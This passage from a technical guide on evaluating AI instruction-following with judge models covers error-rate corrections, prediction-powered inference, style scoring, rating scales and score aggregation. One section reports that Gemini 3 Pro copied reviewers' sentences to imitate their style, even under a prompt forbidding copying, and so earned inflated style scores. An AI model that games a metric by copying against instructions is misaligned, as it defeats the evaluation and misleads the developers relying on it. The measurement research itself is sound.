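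Judge errors also shrink the observed gap between two systems. If the judge has the same error rates for both, the observed gap is the true gap multiplied by 1 − a − r. A true gap of 10 points appears as 9 with Zhu's rates and as 6 with the 30% and 10% rates.

### The cost of a small labeled sample

The developer has to estimate the error rates by having people label some of the verdicts, and a small sample gives imprecise estimates. Suppose the judge model gives 1,000 verdicts and a person labels 100 of them, finding 78 criteria met and 22 unmet. The false acceptance rate then rests on just 22 cases. Lee and colleagues give a formula for the standard error of the corrected share that includes this uncertainty:

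standard error² = [p(1 − p)/N + (1 − t)² a(1 − a)/U + t² r(1 − r)/M] / (1 − a − r)².

N is the number of automated verdicts, and U and M are the numbers of unmet and met criteria in the labeled sample. With Zhu's error rates, the 95% margin around the corrected 78% is about 4 points either way, which is larger than the correction. Even with unlimited automated verdicts, the margin would still be about 3 points, because only the first of the three terms would disappear.

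A less accurate judge model requires more labels for the same margin of error. Suppose the error rates are 30% and 10%, the judge marks 70% of criteria as met, and the 200 labels are split equally between met and unmet criteria. The margin is then about 8 points, even with unlimited automated verdicts. All of these margins are calculated as if the verdicts were independent. Zhu allowed for clustering by question and put the false acceptance rate between 5.5% and 15.5%. Over that range, the corrected figure would be between 76% and 79%.

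A lenient judge model errs mostly on unmet criteria, so labels on those cases are especially valuable. Lee and colleagues suggest labeling a small pilot sample first and then choosing how many met and unmet cases to add. The developer could also write replies that break the instruction, but if those violations are more obvious than real ones, the estimated false acceptance rate will be too low.

### Prediction-powered inference

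Another method, called prediction-powered inference, uses the judge model to get a more precise estimate from the same human labels. In its simplest form, the developer takes the judge model's average over all the criteria and adds the person's average minus the judge model's average on the labeled sample. If the judge model marks 80% of the 1,000 criteria as met, and on a random 100 of them it marks 82% as met and the person marks 79%, the estimate is 80 + (79 − 82) = 77%.

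The method is more precise than using the human labels alone, because the difference between two scorers who usually agree varies less than the labels do. With Zhu's error rates, 100 human labels alone would give a margin of error of about 8 points, and adding 1,000 automated verdicts would reduce it to about 4. Gains in practice can be much smaller. On one set of tasks in *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024), earlier versions of the method gave intervals 91% to 93% as wide as those from human labels alone, and a new version gave intervals 85% as wide.

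A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the judge model's contribution by a weight λ:

estimate = human average on the labeled sample + λ × (judge average on all verdicts − judge average on the labeled sample).

Setting λ = 1 gives the simple method. The developer chooses the λ that makes the estimate most precise. If the judge model is nearly useless, λ falls toward 0 and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) divides the examples into groups before combining human labels and judge scores, which narrowed the confidence intervals further.

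The Rogan–Gladen formula requires the judge model's error rates to be the same in the labeled sample and the full set, but the share of met criteria can differ. Prediction-powered inference doesn't require the error rates to match, but the labeled sample must represent the full set. If the developer deliberately labeled equal numbers of met and unmet criteria, the simple version of this method would give about 75% in the example with Zhu's error rates, instead of the correct 78%. Labeling only the replies that look suspicious would also make the sample unrepresentative. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most work of this kind assumes that researchers choose what to label without regard to earlier results.

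### When the correction fails

The Rogan–Gladen formula becomes unstable when the judge model is close to guessing. The denominator, 1 − a − r, then approaches zero, so small errors in the estimated rates produce large errors in the result. The formula can also give impossible results. With Zhu's rates, an observed 8% would become −3%, because the judge model should call at least 10% of the criteria met even if none are.

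Correcting for the judge model's errors can also mislead when its error rates differ between two systems. Suppose both versions of the chatbot meet 78% of the criteria, but the new version's polished replies lead the judge model to accept 30% of the criteria they fail to meet, compared with 10.4% for the old version. The judge model would mark about 85% of the criteria as met for the new version and 80% for the old one, a false gap of 4.3 points before rounding. Correcting both shares with the old version's error rates would widen that gap to 4.8 points.

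*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a more extreme case on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but a judge model's uncorrected verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both systems' scores with the same error rates widened that deficit to 33.0 points (95% interval 19 to 49). The judge could barely tell Gemma's correct answers from its incorrect ones (1 − a − r was 0.09) but did better with Qwen's (0.38).

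Estimating the error rates separately for each system removed the false confidence, but the new interval put Gemma anywhere from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. PPI++ with separate labels correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead as 14.9 points. Fiedler found this method the most dependable overall and recommends reporting a judge model's error rates for each system. The shared correction can mislead even when those rates appear similar. On mathematics questions, the difference in the judge model's performance was within the margin of error, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind when its true lead was 0.3 points.

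A developer who reuses one set of error rates to test many versions pays for the labels only once. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) estimated a judge model's error rates from 164 labeled pairs of comments and applied them to 65,704 pairs. This assumes the rates are constant, as the paper acknowledges. A developer can check that assumption by labeling a few dozen verdicts for each new version, although a sample that small will reveal only large changes.

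A correction also helps little if the judge model misses whole kinds of violation. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge model that monitored transaction agents in real use and detected about a fifth of the known failure patterns. The paper concludes that a violation rate near zero from such a judge is uninformative, because the failures it can't detect could be rare or common. Only human labels can show how common those failures are.

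Both methods also treat the human labels as correct, so if two people label ambiguous replies differently, the same automated verdicts will yield different corrected scores.

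## Scoring adherence to a style

People find it harder to agree on labels when an instruction concerns the style of a response. Style adherence is how closely a response matches the requested style, which can be a tone, such as warmth, a register, such as formal French, a persona, an author's manner, or a publisher's house rules, such as British spelling and no exclamation marks. A program can check many house rules, but the other kinds of style are harder to define than a word limit. Warmth comes in degrees and has no agreed cutoff, and two equally warm replies may share almost no phrases. "Write like this author" is vaguer still, because a sample of the author's work doesn't show which of its features matter.

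### Style, quality and content

A response can have the requested style and still be badly written or wrong. For example, a customer-service chatbot may warmly refuse a refund that the customer is owed.

Readers can judge style separately from quality. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had professionally trained writers and AI models imitate 50 well-known authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. The readers were 28 people with graduate training in creative writing and 516 other college-educated people. They compared a human excerpt with an AI excerpt and chose the one closer to the author's style and, separately, the better written one. When the AI models worked only from instructions and examples, the general readers chose the AI excerpt about 51% of the time for style and 57% for quality (calculated from the published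 odds ratios). The trained readers chose it less than 30% of the time for both. After ChatGPT had further training on each author's complete works, the trained readers chose its excerpts 74% of the time for style and 58% for quality.

The trained readers also agreed with one another more than the general readers did. When they judged the style of AI models working from instructions, kappa was 0.58 among the trained readers and 0.10 among the general readers. One general reader's verdict is therefore a poor label for a single excerpt, although hundreds of verdicts can still show an average preference. Trained readers aren't always the right standard either, because a developer who wants customers to feel well treated needs to know what customers find warm.

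Quality scores can't replace adherence scores for other kinds of writing instructions. In *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing*, Singh, Eyasir and colleagues (2026) gave six models the requirements for a short story either all at once or over several messages. Giving the requirements all at once improved adherence, structure and effectiveness in the genre. But among the 180 pairs of stories that met the same share of requirements, the advantage in structure was half as large, and the stories written over several messages were slightly more effective in the genre.

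### Counting surface features

The simplest style scorer measures features of a text, such as its average sentence length, variety of words or number of exclamation marks. The score is how close these measurements are to those for a sample of the target style. Very different texts can have the same measurements. For example, a text that alternates between sentences of 5 and 25 words has the same average sentence length as one in which every sentence has 15. A feature can also be a poor measure of the style. A scorer that measured warmth by counting apologies would give a high score to a curt refusal that said "sorry" twice.

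Counts are even weaker evidence when the model is given the target numbers. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Individualized Cognitive Simulation in Large Language Models*, had language models continue recent novels, then compared the continuations with the real ones on word variety, sentiment and sentence length. The closest match came from a prompt that included statistics about the novelist's sentences and sentiment. Some of that match may reflect only the models' ability to hit the numbers in the prompt.

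Another kind of count measures how many phrases a response shares with the author's writing. Copying is the easiest way to raise it.

### Author classifiers and embeddings

A style classifier takes a text and returns the probability that it belongs to a category, such as formal writing. Researchers have long used classifiers to evaluate style transfer, which is rewriting a text in another style while keeping its content. In *Unsupervised Evaluation Metrics and Learning Criteria for Non-Parallel Textual Transfer* (2018), a classifier matched people's choice between two styles for 94% of 100 sentences in one dataset and 84% in another. Real styles rarely fall into two clear categories, and *Evaluating the Evaluation Metrics for Style Transfer* (2021), which covered formality in four languages, found that graded scores reflected people's judgments better than a yes-or-no category.

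Style transfer researchers usually scored style and content separately, as *Evaluating Style Transfer for Text* (2019) did, because a program could get a high style score by printing random sentences in the target style. *Human Judgement as a Compass to Navigate Automatic Metrics for Formality Transfer* (2022) reported that the field still had no standard method.

An embedding can measure how closely a response matches an individual author's style. It turns each text into a long list of numbers and is trained to place texts by the same author closer together than texts by different authors. The style score is the distance between the response and samples of the author's writing. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) applied such an embedding to Amazon reviews. On average, two reviews by the same person were 0.197 apart and two by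 different people were 0.371 apart. A cutoff of 0.265 separated the two groups best. They then showed six language models three reviews by each of 100 people and asked for a new review in the same style, about a different kind of product.

Measured by the embedding, Gemini 3 Pro's reviews came within the cutoff 32.5% of the time, compared with 2.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0% to 1.5% for the other four models. But Gemini had largely reused the reviewers' sentences. With each of two prompts, its reviews contained about 700 exact sentence matches with the samples, whereas the two halves of the reviewers' own writing shared 58. One of the prompts forbade copying, but Gemini still copied with that prompt and got a better style score than with the other (36% within the cutoff, against 29%).

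The cutoff was also generous for these 100 people, whom Gupta and Ishihara had chosen because their reviews were very consistent. Reviews by the same person were only 0.131 apart on average, so an imitation could pass at twice that distance.

A scorer can also reject an author's own writing. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) found that a style model matched texts by real authors to the right author only 69.1% to 81.9% of the time. Even perfect imitations couldn't be expected to be matched more often.

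### Judge models

To score style, a judge model reads a description or sample of the style along with the response. It can recognize warmth in words that a predefined word list would miss, but it can also give a response a high score for a few stereotyped markers of the style, such as dropped h's for a Cockney speaker.

*Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (Jangra, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) compared all three kinds of scorer on 636 cases. Given a sample of an author's writing, each scorer had to pick which of two other texts was closer in style. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

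| Scorer | Other text by a different author, in a different kind of writing | Other text by a different author, in the same kind of writing | Two AI texts, one written with a sample of the author's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU (counts shared phrases) | 86.9% | 70.0% | 63.1% |
| StyleDistance (embedding) | 92.6% | 66.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-4.1 (judge model) | 96.1% | 80.7% | 67.8% |

In the first test, a scorer could succeed by telling an email from a song lyric, without recognizing the author. The third test is closest to how developers use style scores, and in it GPT-4.1's lead over simple phrase counting was within the margin of error. That test also depends on the AI text written with a sample being closer to the author's style. If the AI model failed to imitate the author, as most did in Gupta and Ishihara's study, the "correct" answer means little. People whom Jangra and colleagues asked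 to compare texts agreed 64% of the time about style and 78% about content.

Labels naming a text's author can also change how a judge model evaluates its style. *The human-authorship halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2025) used a book by Raymond Queneau that retells one short anecdote in many styles. For 30 of the styles, 556 people and 13 judge models chose between Queneau's version and one by GPT-4. The judge models chose GPT-4's version 49.4% of the time without labels, 29.8% with correct labels, and 64.1% with the labels swapped. The difference between correct and swapped labels was 34.3 points for the models and 13.7 points, in the same direction, for people. A developer should therefore remove any sign of which system wrote a response before asking for a style rating.

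Studies of personas report mixed agreement with people:

- In *From Facts to Insights* (2026), GPT-5.1's scores for role-playing agents on 200 queries had correlations of 0.82 and 0.84 with those of two annotators, who correlated at 0.88 with each other.
- *Persistent Personas?* (2025) compared a judge model with one of the study's own authors on 50 items of each type. Their five-point ratings of dialogue matched exactly 64% of the time and were within one point 94% of the time. For instructions specific to a role, kappa was 0.44.
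- In *PersonaEval* (2025), the best judge models identified which character was speaking in about 69% of cases, while people managed 90.8%.

These figures aren't directly comparable. Correlation doesn't measure differences in leniency, and agreement within one point is easy to reach when most ratings are 4 or 5. Identifying a speaker is also a different task from judging whether a reply fits a known character.

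The wording of the scale can also lead to confusion between partial adherence and uncertainty. *Do LLMs Understand Personality?* (2026) includes a basic judge instruction in which a 3 out of 5 means "mixed, borderline, or genuinely uncertain". A reply that is half in character would get the same score as one the judge model can't assess.

Results from the two large benchmarks of single criteria seem to conflict on how hard style is to judge. Wen and colleagues found that judge models did worst on constraints about style and social situation, where they also trailed people by the widest margin. Pan and colleagues found that four judge models were right about tone 79% to 87% of the time, and three of the four did better on tone than overall. The models were right about personas only 71% to 82% of the time, and three of the four did worse on personas than overall. The conflict over tone may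 come from the labels, because Pan and colleagues used models to label the data, which probably removed the most debatable judgments of tone. Wen and colleagues also doubt that yes-or-no verdicts suit constraints about style and social situation, which is consistent with the earlier finding on formality.

### Letting the judge model choose the texts

How well human ratings can test an automated score depends on which texts the humans read. In the study of novels, Zhang and colleagues gave seven language models the opening chapters of five new novels with 11 types of prompt, which added information such as a profile of the author. Each model wrote ten continuations per novel and prompt type, and the researchers kept the one that shared the most wording with the real continuation. GPT-4 Turbo then scored the remaining 385 texts, rating their style from 1 to 5. For each novel and prompt type,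 five literature students rated the text with the highest overall score from GPT-4 Turbo, 55 texts in all.

The students therefore never saw the texts that the judge model had scored poorly compared with others of the same type, so their ratings couldn't reveal any good imitations it had underrated. Choosing the top-scoring texts also favors those that the judge model overrated, and it reduces the variation in scores, which tends to lower the correlation. In a simple model with bell-shaped scores, a correlation of 0.7 between judge and readers across all texts would fall to about 0.52 among the top-scoring texts from groups of seven.

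The published averages also cover different sets of texts. For each prompt type, the judge model's average covers 35 texts and the students' covers five. The author profile prompt type ranked first for style in the judge model's scores, with an average of 3.09, but tied for sixth in the students' scores, with 2.40. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the judge model has a blind spot, but the 30 texts that the students didn't read could also explain the difference. Across the 11 prompt types, the two sets of style averages have a correlation of about 0.5. The correlation drops to about −0.1 without the type that the students rated highest and the type that both the students and the judge model rated lowest.

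The students could have read a random 55 of the 385 texts, or equal numbers from each rating level, in the same time, and that sample would have included texts that the judge model rated low.

### False alarms in a deployed system

MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools, uses judge models to check its products' replies for failures. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) describes 21 of these evaluators, each with its own rubric for one kind of failure. Four concern tone and role, and check for replies that imitate human feelings, praise students excessively, stray from education or fail to steer a student back to the task. Two others resemble house style rules, one against typical AI phrasing and one based on a well-known style guide.

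On 2,482 invented test cases, the original 21 evaluators raised 4,002 flags, of which only 24 (0.6%) were real failures. When violations are rare, even a low rate of false rejection can make most flags false. For example, if 5 of 1,000 replies are cold and a judge model flags all 5 but also wrongly flags 1% of the others, about two-thirds of its flags will be false.

A count can also mislead a judge model when it scores excessive praise. An earlier rubric set a limit of three praise phrases in a short passage, so the judge model flagged warm replies that named real strengths in a student's work and then suggested corrections. Under the revised rubric, the judge model should flag a reply only if the praise is clearly excessive and dominates the reply, and the count is only supporting evidence.

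Rohlfs and colleagues loosened other rubrics in similar ways, chose a judge model for each evaluator, and had most evaluators raise a flag only if several repeated runs all found a failure. The suite then raised 88 flags, of which 43 (48.9%) were real failures. The share of cases flagged by the evaluator for AI phrasing fell from 43.7% to 0.04%. The four tone and role evaluators, which had each flagged between 0.3% and 2.0% of cases, now flagged none.

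The team wrote 12 to 79 blatant failures for each evaluator to check that it wasn't avoiding false alarms by passing every reply. The final versions caught all of these failures, but how many moderately gushing replies they miss is unknown. The team tuned the evaluators on the same 2,482 cases and used different methods to check the flags before and after tuning, so the improvement may be smaller on new cases.

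Five broader evaluators, which mostly checked replies against all the instructions in a conversation, still flagged 2% to 21% of cases. The team now recommends a separate evaluator for each important instruction.

### Testing a style score

A developer can test a style score by varying style and content separately. Queneau's retellings of one anecdote, for example, vary the style and keep the content the same. For the chatbot, the developer could write a warm and a curt reply about a router fault, and another such pair about a refused refund, keeping the facts the same and the length roughly equal within each pair. People who haven't seen the scores should first confirm that the warm replies are warmer. Suppose the judge model then gives these average ratings for warmth.

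| Content | Warm replies | Curt replies |
|---|---|---|
| Router fault | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Refused refund | 3.6 | 1.6 |

The gap of 2.0 in each row shows that the rating responds to style. The gap of 0.9 in each column comes from content, because the judge model gives a reply a lower rating for refusing a refund, even when the refusal is kindly worded. If the new version of the chatbot refuses more refunds than the old one, it will appear colder than it is.

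The same approach can test for the other faults. Adding "Great question!" to a dismissive reply shouldn't raise its warmth rating much, and making a warm reply slightly clumsy shouldn't lower that reply's rating much. A scorer that rates imitations of an author should place an unseen passage by the real author near the top, and a separate check for copying should reject a text assembled from the author's sentences.

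## Choosing the rating scale and combining the verdicts

In the example of the warm and curt replies, ratings from 1 to 5 showed that the judge model marked down warm refusals. Yes-or-no verdicts would probably have hidden this, because a judge model that rates two warm replies 4.5 and 3.6 would most likely call both warm. A developer has to choose how fine a rating scale the judge model should use and how to combine its verdicts into one score, and either choice can change which system scores higher.

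### What each format asks of the judge model

| Format | What the judge model must decide | What the score loses | Common failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Whether the reply passes a cutoff | How far the reply is from the cutoff | Borderline replies flip, while other changes go unrecorded |
| 3 to 7 levels | Which level fits best | Differences within a level | Crowding on a few levels, uneven steps |
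| 10 or 100 points | Which number fits best, usually without a description of each | Little in principle | Bunching near the top, unused points |
| Comparison | Which of two replies is better | Whether either reply complies, and how far apart they are | Picking a winner between equals |

Yes-or-no verdicts look stable partly because they can't record small changes. When *JudgeSense* (2026) tested judge models with reworded instructions, most changes in their five-point coherence ratings were a single point. Counting only whether the same ratings were at least 4 removed 58.6% of the measured effect of rewording.

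Adding a third verdict lowers agreement only slightly if its meaning is clear. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for software specifications, pairs of judge verdicts matched 94.1% of the time (kappa 0.836) when the only options were "satisfied" and "not satisfied". They matched 92.3% of the time (kappa 0.819) when "not satisfied" was split into criteria that the response contradicted and criteria it merely failed to satisfy. Five levels can be too many to tell apart. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of language models, first tried to define five levels for each criterion. It switched to yes-or-no verdicts because, for some criteria, the levels were so close together that even human experts struggled to apply them.

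On short scales, judge models often miss by one level. When Rao and Callison-Burch tested Gemini 3 Flash on 100 chatbot conversations, its ratings on four criteria with ordered levels matched the reference exactly only 38% to 58% of the time, but were within one level 85% to 93% of the time. The ratings clustered toward the ends of the scale. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) found the opposite on clinical scores from 0 to 5, where three language models avoided both ends and overused 1 and 4. Because the pattern varies, a developer has to check the distribution of ratings.

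Longer scales allow finer distinctions, but judge models may not make them. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), two Qwen models rating mathematical solutions from 1 to 10 gave mostly scores near 10, while two GPT-OSS models used much of the range. One Llama model in *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) gave almost every item an 8. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 scored Thai bar exam essays on a scale with half points. Its written explanations were coherent legal analyses, but all 15 of its scores on the essays that several graders marked were either 3.5 or 7.5, so in practice the scale gave a pass/fail verdict with a cutoff that nobody had chosen.

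Comparing two responses directly avoids having to define what a score of 7 means, but it pushes the judge model to find a difference. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, built pairs of responses that met the same three format requirements, but one response was more assertive, wordier or more flattering. Four judge models gave both responses the same score in 85% to 93% of pairs when they scored each one separately from 1 to 7, but declared a tie in only 2% to 7% when they compared them directly. On MT-Bench, adding one of these features to a losing response made it win about 35% of direct comparisons, but only about 9% of comparisons between separate scores. The 9% figure may be lower partly because separate scoring is insensitive to differences of any kind.

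Comparing responses can still work better than scoring them one at a time when the judge model is capable. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) found that GPT-4o, at its best settings for each method, picked the preferred response in RewardBench 90.5% of the time with comparisons and 88.0% with single scores. Llama 3.1 8B did better with single scores (79.3%) than with comparisons (74.2%).

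### Level descriptions and worked examples

A scale with only numbers leaves their meaning up to the judge model. Anchors define the numbers through level descriptions or worked examples. For warmth, a 5 might be described as a reply that "responds to this customer's particular trouble", a 3 as one that "is polite but impersonal" and a 1 as one that "is cold or dismissive". A worked example is a sample reply with the score it deserves.

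In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025) removed anchors while keeping the responses the same. GPT-4o rated each answer to open-ended tasks five times on a scale from 1 to 5, using written criteria that described every score and a reference answer that deserved a 5.

| What GPT-4o received | Correlation with human ratings | Agreement with itself (alpha) |
|---|---|---|
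| Criteria and reference answer | 0.666 | 0.908 |
| Reference answer only | 0.591 | 0.909 |
| Criteria only | 0.638 | 0.921 |
| Neither | 0.487 | 0.896 |

Removing both anchors greatly weakened the correlation with human ratings but barely changed GPT-4o's agreement with itself. Describing only levels 1 and 5 worked as well as describing all five, so the middle descriptions may not be worth writing.

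Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, seems to contradict Yamauchi and colleagues' finding that the criteria matter more than the reference answer. Six low-cost judge configurations graded answers to 12 exam questions. The intraclass correlation among them was 0.880 with full rubrics and 0.888 after Lin deleted the criteria and levels but kept the official answer. When Lin also removed the official answer, the correlation fell to 0.628 and scores rose by an average of 7.4% of full marks. But Lin had no human ratings and measured only whether judges agreed with each other, and the GPT-4o results show that a judge's scores can stay consistent while agreeing less with people's. The finding also may not extend to qualities such as warmth, because exam questions tend to have right answers, while one sample of a warm reply can't settle which other replies are warm.

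Clearer wording can have the same uneven effect. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 clarified the rubrics of three benchmarks without using human labels. Five judge models then agreed more with each other but no more with people, presumably because they had converged on Claude's reading of the rubrics.

Worked examples also help with yes-or-no criteria, though the gain may be small. Giving Gemini 3 Flash five graded answers raised its accuracy on chemistry criteria from 78.0% to 80.7%, according to Rao and Callison-Burch. The examples corrected 54 verdicts but introduced 32 new errors. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend balancing the examples between met and unmet criteria, so that the judge model doesn't learn to expect one verdict.

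Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) found in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* that judge models favor rating levels at particular positions in the list, and that averaging scores over a few random orders usually reduces the resulting error. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes further checks that a developer could copy, such as listing the levels from 5 down to 1 or replacing the numbers with letters or Roman numerals.

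### Five, ten or a hundred points

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six judge models rate the same 150 items on three scales. The table gives the intraclass correlation between the students' average and the judge models' average.

| Items | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six benchmarks | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
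| STS-B (similarity of sentences) | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| MT-Bench (chatbot answers) | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

The 0–5 scale did best overall and on four of the six benchmarks. On MT-Bench, the closest of the six to instruction following, 0–10 did best. Each benchmark contributed only 25 items, so chance could explain both this exception and the small overall lead of 0–5 over 0–100. Because raters could use fractions on every scale, the study provides better evidence about what range a scale should have than about how many separate levels it should have.

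Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, compared rating scales with three, five and seven levels. Seven judge models rated the same dialogues using slightly different wordings of the judge instruction. The researchers measured the share of variation in estimated quality that came from real differences between dialogues rather than uncertainty in the estimates. For naturalness, this share ranged across judge models from 0.57 to 0.87 with three levels, 0.91 to 0.95 with five, and 0.81 to 0.95 with seven. Five levels therefore gave higher shares than three, but seven gave no consistent improvement over five. The share measures only how consistent a judge model is with itself.

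Scores on different scales aren't interchangeable, even after conversion. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini score the same responses on 13 numeric ranges and converted the results to a scale from 0 to 100. The average for responses to IFEval's prompts was 83.2 with a 0–5 range, 81.4 with 0–10 and 82.5 with 0–100. But switching from 0–5 to 0–100 changed 24.2% of the individual IFEval scores by more than 10 points, the most that rounding to the nearest of six levels can explain.

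Some of those changes are probably ordinary variation between runs. Kim and colleagues used the same unusual range, 0.74 to 1.48, in two experiments. On the benchmark Arena-Hard, ratings on this range differed from the 0–5 ratings by more than 10 points for 28.8% of responses in one experiment and 13.8% in the other. Even so, a developer should score every version on the same scale and avoid unusual ranges.

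### Finer scores from the judge model's probabilities

A language model chooses each word or number by assigning a probability to every option. When a judge model prints "4", it may have given 4 a probability of 60%, 5 a probability of 30% and 3 a probability of 10%. G-Eval, a scoring method from 2023, uses these probabilities as weights:

score = Σ (level × probability of that level).

Weighting each rating by its probability gives this reply a score of 5 × 0.3 + 4 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.1 = 4.2. A second reply with the probabilities of 3 and 5 swapped scores 3.8, although the judge model would print "4" for both. G-Eval's developers wanted to break such ties. According to Rao and Callison-Burch, the developers had found that judge models' scores cluster on one rating and that the models return whole numbers even when asked for decimals.

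Weighted scores usually identify the better response more accurately than printed ones, as they did in 92 of the 120 cases that Wang and colleagues tested. When GPT-4o scored responses singly on a nine-point scale without an explanation, weighting raised its accuracy on RewardBench from 84.0% to 88.0%. The gain was smaller when the judge model wrote an explanation first, because it then usually gave nearly all the probability to one score. Using a longer scale instead of weighting did not reduce ties. GPT-4o's most likely scores tied in 17% of pairs on a nine-point scale and 20% on a 99-point scale.

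Some commercial models don't provide their probabilities, so a developer can instead ask for several ratings at a temperature above 0 and average them. In the experiment by Yamauchi and colleagues, the mean of five GPT-4o ratings correlated at 0.666 with human ratings, compared with 0.648 for the median, 0.647 for the most common rating and 0.635 for a single rating without random sampling.

Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, tried to reduce contradictions between a judge model's single scores and its direct comparisons. They combined probability weights with a 100-point scale, then converted the result back to five points. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, the share of pairs with a contradiction fell from 23.3% to 14.9%. G-Eval's older approach achieved most of that reduction, reaching 15.8%, while the 100-point scale alone reached 17.9%.

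The definition of a contradiction explains much of this. A pair counts as contradictory if the two responses get the same score but the comparison picks a winner, and whole-number ratings on a five-point scale often tie. Even breaking those ties at random would agree with the comparison half the time. Accuracy improved only slightly. With the same judge model, TrustJudge's five-point score was closer to a human-checked score than the ordinary rating was in 51.8% of cases. A finer scale can break ties without moving scores closer to people's, which removes most of the apparent conflict with Li and colleagues, who found no advantage for a 100-point scale.

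### When an average misleads

Ratings from 1 to 5 are ordinal, which means their order is meaningful but the distances between them may not be. Averaging them still treats every step as equal.

Suppose the old version of the customer-service chatbot gets a 4 for all 40 replies, while the new version gets 24 fives and 16 threes. The averages are 4.0 and 4.2, as in the release notes. If a 3 is impersonal, a 4 is warm and a 5 is only slightly warmer, the developer might decide to count a 4 as 4.5 and leave 3 and 5 unchanged. The old version then averages 4.5 and the new one still averages 4.2, although the replies and their ranking are the same as before. The old version has the higher average whenever the step from 3 to 4 is more than one and a half times the step from 4 to 5.

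Comparing the share of replies that score at or above each level shows whether the spacing between levels can change which version has the higher average. Every reply from the old version scored at least 4, but none scored 5. For the new version, 60% of replies scored at least 4, and all of those scored 5. The old version leads at a cutoff of 4 and the new version leads at 5, so the winner depends on the spacing. If one version had at least as large a share as the other at every cutoff, its average could not be lower under any spacing that kept the levels in order.

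Choi and colleagues avoid assuming equal steps by using a graded response model, a method from educational testing. The probability that a response receives level k or higher is

P(rating ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − βₖ))),

where θ is the response's underlying quality, βₖ is the quality at which it has an even chance of reaching level k, and α is how sharply the judge model separates good responses from bad ones. The thresholds βₖ can be any distance apart, and the data determine them. For ratings of text, Choi and colleagues found that judge models and people generally ordered quality in the same direction but spaced it differently. The model needs far more ratings than a simple average does, and it can't estimate a threshold for a level that the judge model never uses.

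Averaging remains a reasonable default. It uses every rating, whereas the median of 40 ratings may stay at 4 after a real improvement. Modest differences in the spacing between steps seldom reverse a clear lead. Yamauchi and colleagues got a better correlation from means, which is some support for averaging, although an ordinary correlation also treats the steps as equal. If developers report the share of replies at each level next to the average, readers can apply a different spacing.

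### From many verdicts to one total

Yes-or-no verdicts avoid the question of how ratings are spaced, but the developer still has to combine them. Suppose the old and new versions of a model each reply to ten customers who report faults, and each reply is judged on five criteria: it has fewer than 100 words, contains no list, acknowledges the trouble, suggests one thing to try, and gives the support line's number. Six of the old version's replies meet all five criteria, while the other four neither acknowledge the trouble nor suggest anything to try. Three of the new version's replies meet all five, and the other seven omit only the support number.

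| Rule | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Share of criteria met | 84% | 86% |
| All or nothing | 60% | 30% |
| Weighted sum: support number worth 5 points, the rest 1 each | 91% | 61% |
| Weighted sum: acknowledging the trouble worth 5 points, the rest 1 each | 73% | 92% |

Scoring a reply by the share of criteria it meets rewards partial compliance and treats all criteria as equally important. All-or-nothing scoring suits uses where one failure spoils the reply, but it ignores the difference between one failure and four, and it magnifies the effect of judge errors on long checklists. A weighted sum can reflect what customers need if someone can justify the weights. Among medical benchmarks, HealthBench Professional gives partial credit, while PhysicianBench passes a case only if every checkpoint passes (*InclusionMed*, 2026).

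Multiplying scores is a compromise between partial credit and all-or-nothing scoring. Singh and colleagues multiplied the share of a story's requirements that a model met by its rating for structure, after converting the rating from 1–5 to 0–1. The product is high only if both scores are high. The conversion brings back the problem of spacing, because a rating has no natural zero. When the models received their requirements over several messages, the average structure rating fell from 3.231 to 2.755, which is a 15% drop on the original scale but a 21% drop after the conversion.

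### HealthBench's weights

HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations, is a prominent example of weighted criteria. Physicians wrote a rubric for each conversation and gave each criterion between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for harmful or mistaken content. A judge model gives a yes-or-no verdict on each one. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) gives the formula:

score = (points for all criteria met, including negative ones) / (sum of the positive points).

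Suppose a rubric gives 10 points for advising emergency care, 6 for asking about medication and 4 for plain language, and subtracts 8 for recommending an unsafe dose. A response that advises emergency care in plain language but recommends the unsafe dose scores (10 + 4 − 8)/20 = 30%. Without that recommendation, it would score 70%. Negative points also change the effect of judge errors, because a judge model that too readily marks criteria as met will raise scores through the positive criteria and lower them through the negative ones.

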